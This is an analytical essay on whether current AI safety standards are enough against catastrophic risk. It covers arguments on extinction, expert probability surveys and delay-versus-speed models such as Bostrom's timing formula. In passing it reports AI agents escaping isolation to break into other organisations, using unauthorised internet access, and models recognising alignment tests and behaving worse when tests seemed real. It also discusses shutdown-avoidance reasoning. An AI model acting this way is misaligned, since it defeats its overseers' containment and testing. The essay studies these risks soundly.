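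Quick detection is enough only if staff can act before the model does serious damage. In July the agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's servers, so staff would have had plenty of time to respond if monitoring had been switched on. A more capable model might do the same in less than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows staff to check a severe alert.

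## Does the argument that current standards are insufficient succeed?

The models that broke into other organisations in 2026 were nowhere near capable of ending civilisation. The argument for stricter standards is mainly about more capable systems that nobody has built yet, so these incidents can't settle it. In its general form the argument has four premises:

1. The systems that companies are now developing, or their near successors, could cause an irreversible catastrophe.
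2. There may be no second attempt after such a catastrophe, so a developer must show beforehand that a system is safe.
3. Current methods do not show this.
4. Companies' commitments do not reliably stop development when nobody has shown it.

If all four premises are true, current standards let companies risk an irreversible catastrophe without showing that the risk is acceptably small. The word "could" in the first premise is too weak on its own, since almost any powerful technology could lead to disaster in some imaginable way. The argument works only if the probability is high enough to justify expensive precautions.

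### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains the most pessimistic defence of the first premise. The MIRI Technical Governance Team summarises the book's thesis as saying that building advanced superintelligence with present-day machine learning would lead to human extinction.

Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour, and many different aims would produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them survive. But their descendants now eat ice cream and use contraception. A superintelligence's aims might be just as loosely connected to what its developers rewarded.

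Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. In an example Russell often uses, a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee while it's off. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. A superintelligence that did not care about people would have reasons to take the energy and materials they need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be capable enough to succeed, and that people would die as a side effect.

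In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objects that this "mistakes a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He says the argument assumes a model with one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike characters from the text they learn from. Later training mostly selects among these characters. The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book, objects to the comparison with evolution because developers, unlike evolution, can watch a model in many situations, choose its training data and correct it.

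In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström responds to Amodei's objection by arguing that if Amodei has learned something in the laboratory that makes instrumental convergence unlikely, he should explain the reasoning instead of appealing to his experience. That is a fair demand, but Yudkowsky and Soares have even more to prove because they claim near-certainty.

However, the first premise doesn't depend on their version. Amodei accepts a milder one, in which models behave unpredictably, some of their strange behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some of that will be destructive. For example, a model might conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat every other player. He thinks catastrophe is a real risk, though not inevitable or even probable from first principles. Someone can therefore reject nearly everything distinctive in the book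 and still accept that these systems could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject more of the argument. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products. Other organisations have to change how they work before they can use it, and they do this most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

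Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system may be extremely good at a task but have little effect on the world unless people give it access to things that matter. A hospital or a bank would try a system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones, so a system that badly misread its instructions would fail early, while the damage was small. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, for instance through better cyber defences, than restrict who may develop AI, because restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and governments.

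Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption fits most of the economy well, but AI companies less well. A lab uses its newest model internally long before a hospital does, so slow adoption elsewhere would not slow recursive self-improvement inside the lab. People also do not always decide what access a system has. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents used internet access that nobody had given them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the most doubtful part of the first premise is "near successors", because developers and governments would have decades to improve their standards before a system became powerful enough to matter.

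Some philosophers also criticize the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI turned out to be weak, work on poverty, global health and climate change would look more attractive by comparison.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

In surveys, informed people disagree widely about the first premise. The best-known surveys are by AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts asked some of them for the probability of future advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this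 question, and their answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large numbers.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had risen to 10%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

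Other groups have asked about different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives an expert panel's estimates of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus on extinction from any cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers much smaller catastrophes.

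| Who answered | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk*) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (SMARTmania) | The same | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, at some point by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly to 2030, 10% if rapidly |
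| Metaculus users, March 2026 (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
| 272 experts, late 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks*) | A given AI risk causes, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. The AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which some people would consider much less bad, and it sets no date. DailyAI reports that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance in 2023 ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on which of several similar questions they answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the question's framing. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and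 those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of "doom" from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI (below 0.01%), Bengio (20%) and Yudkowsky (above 95%), but warns that people mean different things by the word. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gives more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His estimate therefore doesn't show how dangerous AI would be under stricter standards.

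Familiarity with the subject affects the answers, but the direction of the bias is unclear. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, so some low estimates may come from people who haven't considered the arguments. But people who seek out the arguments are often worried already. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%.

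Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models gave a median answer of 10% to the AI Impacts question, with nine-tenths of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is not independent evidence, because the models were trained on much the same text, including the published estimates.

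Narayanan and Kapoor think such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because nobody has a record of similar events or a tested theory from which to calculate them. They are right that a median of 10% is not a measurement. But a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide whether to guard against the risk. Even a probability just under LeCun's 0.01%, spread evenly over a century, is almost one in a million a year, about a hundred times the limit Russell proposes. To reject the first premise under that limit, a critic would have to put the risk well below LeCun's figure.

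### Must developers show safety in advance?

Engineers usually learn from accidents, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superintelligence. They compare it to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch. Developers can test alignment methods only on systems too weak to overpower them, but the methods must then work the first time on a system that could. Bengio draws a similar conclusion from the precautionary principle. When harm would be irreversible and nobody can rule it out, he wants caution before there is proof of danger.

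The main alternative is gradual deployment, in which a company releases a series of slightly more capable models and learns from each. OpenAI defended this approach in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to adapt and that developers can't predict every problem in the laboratory. The 2026 incidents give this some support, because OpenAI found weaknesses in its isolation and monitoring that it had not anticipated.

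The dispute depends heavily on how suddenly capabilities improve. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the case for having only one attempt assumes a sudden leap, and that the book does not defend this assumption well enough. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, most of what developers learned from the earlier model should still apply.

Small steps don't guarantee a small total risk, though. Suppose one large leap to superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. If developers instead took ten steps, each with a 1% risk, the total would be about 10%. But with a 3% risk per step, the total would be about 26%, higher than for the leap. Gradual deployment helps only if developers learn enough at each step to keep the next one safe.

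Developers can learn from failures only if they notice them, survive them and have time to correct them. They would learn nothing from misbehaviour that a model hid. Time is already short in biology, where companies release new models faster than researchers can finish laboratory trials.

Gradual deployment is also compatible with the second premise. A developer could use its experience with one model as evidence that the next will be safe, and wait until that evidence was good enough. Aviation regulators treat new versions of existing aircraft this way. The premise rules out going ahead with the next model and finding out afterwards whether the experience carried over.

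### Have developers shown it, and would they stop?

Amodei comes closest to denying the third premise. He writes that the risks of building AI depend on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". His earlier essay describes these choices. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that describes a good character, uses interpretability to check what is happening inside the model, monitors its behaviour and publishes the problems it finds. Amodei hopes that together these methods will catch problems that any one of them would miss.

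Even if Amodei is right about what developers could achieve, the third premise concerns what they have shown, and his own evidence supports that premise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal state to make it treat a test as a real situation, it behaved worse. Amodei concludes that this makes any testing before release much more uncertain.

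His target for 2026 was for Claude to "almost never" go against the spirit of its constitution. Claude's six break-ins in 141,006 test runs might meet that target by ordinary engineering standards, but that rate would be far too high for a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the third premise differently, arguing that safety depends on how and where people use a model, so testing the model alone can't establish it. Email filters, for example, can stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. On this view, current methods don't show models to be safe, but they don't need to. This is a good reply for many kinds of misuse, but it is less convincing for a model that escapes from the company that built it, because the first line of defence is then the developer's own.

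The fourth premise is the least controversial, because some company leaders accept most of it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026, so their commitments have some effect. But each company decided when to stop and when to resume, and several safety frameworks allow weaker rules if a rival is careless. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk have all given rather high estimates of the risk, around 10–25%, while continuing to develop AI. They may sincerely believe that stopping alone would make things worse, but if so, their commitments will not reliably stop them.

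### Today's models and superintelligence

People who call current standards inadequate may mean that the standards are inadequate for today's models, that they would be inadequate for superintelligence, or that a particular stricter standard would do better. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

For today's models, the four premises give only limited support to stricter standards, because the first is doubtful. Experts who reviewed the evidence up to December 2025 concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a serious loss of control. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter rules, still grants that safeguards solve most of today's problems in practice. A better case against current standards would hold even if superintelligence were impossible. Models have attacked real companies, labs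 mostly judge their own evidence, and a biological weapon could kill millions without threatening humanity's survival. Independent audits and compulsory incident reports would be reasonable responses to these problems.

The argument is much stronger for superintelligence. Nobody has shown that current methods could control a system far more intelligent than people. Defenders of the current frameworks can reply that these were written for current models and will improve as capabilities do. That is a good reply if superintelligence is decades away, but a poor one if it might arrive within a few years, because companies were already struggling to test their existing models when they wrote and revised their present rules.

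The disagreement about timing is therefore important. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Others expect much slower progress. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers in which 52.4% thought that even human-level AI would require a fundamental discovery. Still, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Given these figures, if the pessimists are right, a government that waits for agreement will probably act too late.

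None of this shows that MIRI's treaty, or any other particular standard, would be an improvement. A stricter standard can fail to reduce the risk, and delay also has disadvantages.

### What a year of delay costs

Suppose that eight billion people are alive and more capable AI would save a fixed number of lives every year. Delaying it by a year would lose that many lives but give researchers another year to make AI safer. If the risk of extinction is *p* and a year's research removes a fraction *g* of it, the delay saves 8 billion × *p* × *g* expected lives.

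The table uses two values for the number of lives AI would save each year. The lower, 10 million, is the invented figure used earlier. The higher, 62 million, is roughly the number of people who die each year, so saving that many would require superintelligence to end all death immediately.

| Risk if developers go ahead now | Share of it that a year's research removes | Expected lives saved by waiting | Worth it if AI saves 10 million a year? | Worth it if AI saves 62 million a year? |
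|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 40 million | Yes | No |
| 10% | 10% | 80 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 1% | 8 million | No | No |
| 2% | 10% | 16 million | Yes | No |
| 0.01% | 100% | 800,000 | No | No |

If LeCun is right about the risk, a year's delay would not be worthwhile, at least for people alive today, even if it removed the danger completely. If the risk is 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, a year's delay is worthwhile if safety progress during that year removes more than 1.25% of the risk on the lower estimate of AI's benefits, or more than 7.8% on the higher one.

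None of the surveys above asked about that rate, and the evidence on it is poor. OpenAI and Apollo Research's work on deception suggests fast progress, but the result is uncertain because the models recognized the tests, and nobody knows how much of such progress would carry over to a superintelligence. Even Scher and colleagues at MIRI think that a five-year pause might be too short, though it might also reduce the risk substantially.

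A pause also carries some risk, because people can keep running dangerous models that already exist. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the risk still ahead with this "hazard of standing still". As an invented example, if the risk still ahead is 10% and a month's research would remove a fiftieth of it, pausing for that month lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. The pause is worthwhile as long as existing models add less risk than that during the month. A pause that left poorly secured models running could fail this test.

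### Bostrom's argument for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to existential risk from AI, has made the most detailed argument against long delays. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. The surgery may kill the patient, but the patient will die without it. Humanity also faces deaths while it waits, since about 170,000 people die every day.

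He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. Superintelligence could improve medicine enough to keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at a 20-year-old's death rate people would live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

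In practice developers could also launch later, after more safety research. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the present annual death rate and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

and if the result is negative, developers should launch at once. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. With a 5% risk and the same rate of progress, there should be no wait at all. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours one because the work is soon done.

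These short waits depend on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has the same chance of dying each year. An average of 40 remaining years then requires an annual death rate of 2.5%, which for eight billion people means 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old, so he overestimates how many would die during a short delay. If his formula uses the present death rate of about 0.78% instead, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years, and with a 10% risk, the best policy changes from launching at once to waiting four and a half years. The true waits would be somewhat shorter, since today's population will age in the meantime, but still much longer than Bostrom's.

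The results also depend on values. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately, but this changes to never launching if people value each year of future life 3% less than the year before.

Haggstrom has more basic objections. Bostrom counts only people alive now, although he became famous for stressing how many people might live in the future. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a delay would mostly postpone them. Bostrom acknowledges that he left future generations for later work. He also appears to have written, in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he would not argue that the paper's perspective is the correct one. The paper therefore shows how far concern for existing people could justify haste, but not that haste is right.

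Häggström also thinks that most people would refuse to trade even a small chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live a thousand years. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes the risk. Asking for consent is reasonable, but it also complicates the case for delay, because people dying of cancer have not consented to wait. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch.

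### Which stricter standard would do better?

Bostrom favours a pause at one point in development, although critics of the paper see him as an accelerationist. He would move quickly until developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then wait for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Researchers could study the real system during that time, so each month should improve safety more than a month of theoretical work does now. This proposal is closer to requiring a safety case before deployment than to MIRI's limit on training.

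Bostrom's pause would begin only once the dangerous system existed, which is too late unless that system can be contained. If it can be, pausing then is better than pausing earlier, because the research is more useful. But OpenAI's agents escaped from systems that the company thought were isolated, and MIRI wants to stop earlier because it doesn't trust anyone to hold a dangerous system safely.

Of the options compared here, the halt has the largest downsides, even though it exempts existing and narrow models. The safety benefit of a long halt is less certain, because governments might enforce the ceiling on training but fund little safety research.

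Any of these standards could also make matters worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways for a pause to backfire. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, or an exemption for national security might push the work into military projects. Suppose a year's pause has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 30% chance of raising it by two. On average, it lowers the risk by only 0.1 points, which prevents 8 million expected deaths. The pause would not be worth losing 10 million lives, even though it would probably make AI safer.

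Requiring a safety case in advance does better on both counts. It delays only models with inadequate safety evidence, and a developer can end the delay only by producing better evidence, so the time is more likely to go into safety work. On the lower estimate of AI's benefits, a three-month delay would lead to 2.5 million more deaths, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by just over 0.03 percentage points. But this advantage depends on a regulator that can tell a good safety case from a bad one. If the regulator approved a dangerous system because the paperwork was convincing, people would have lost the benefits of AI during the delay without avoiding the catastrophe.
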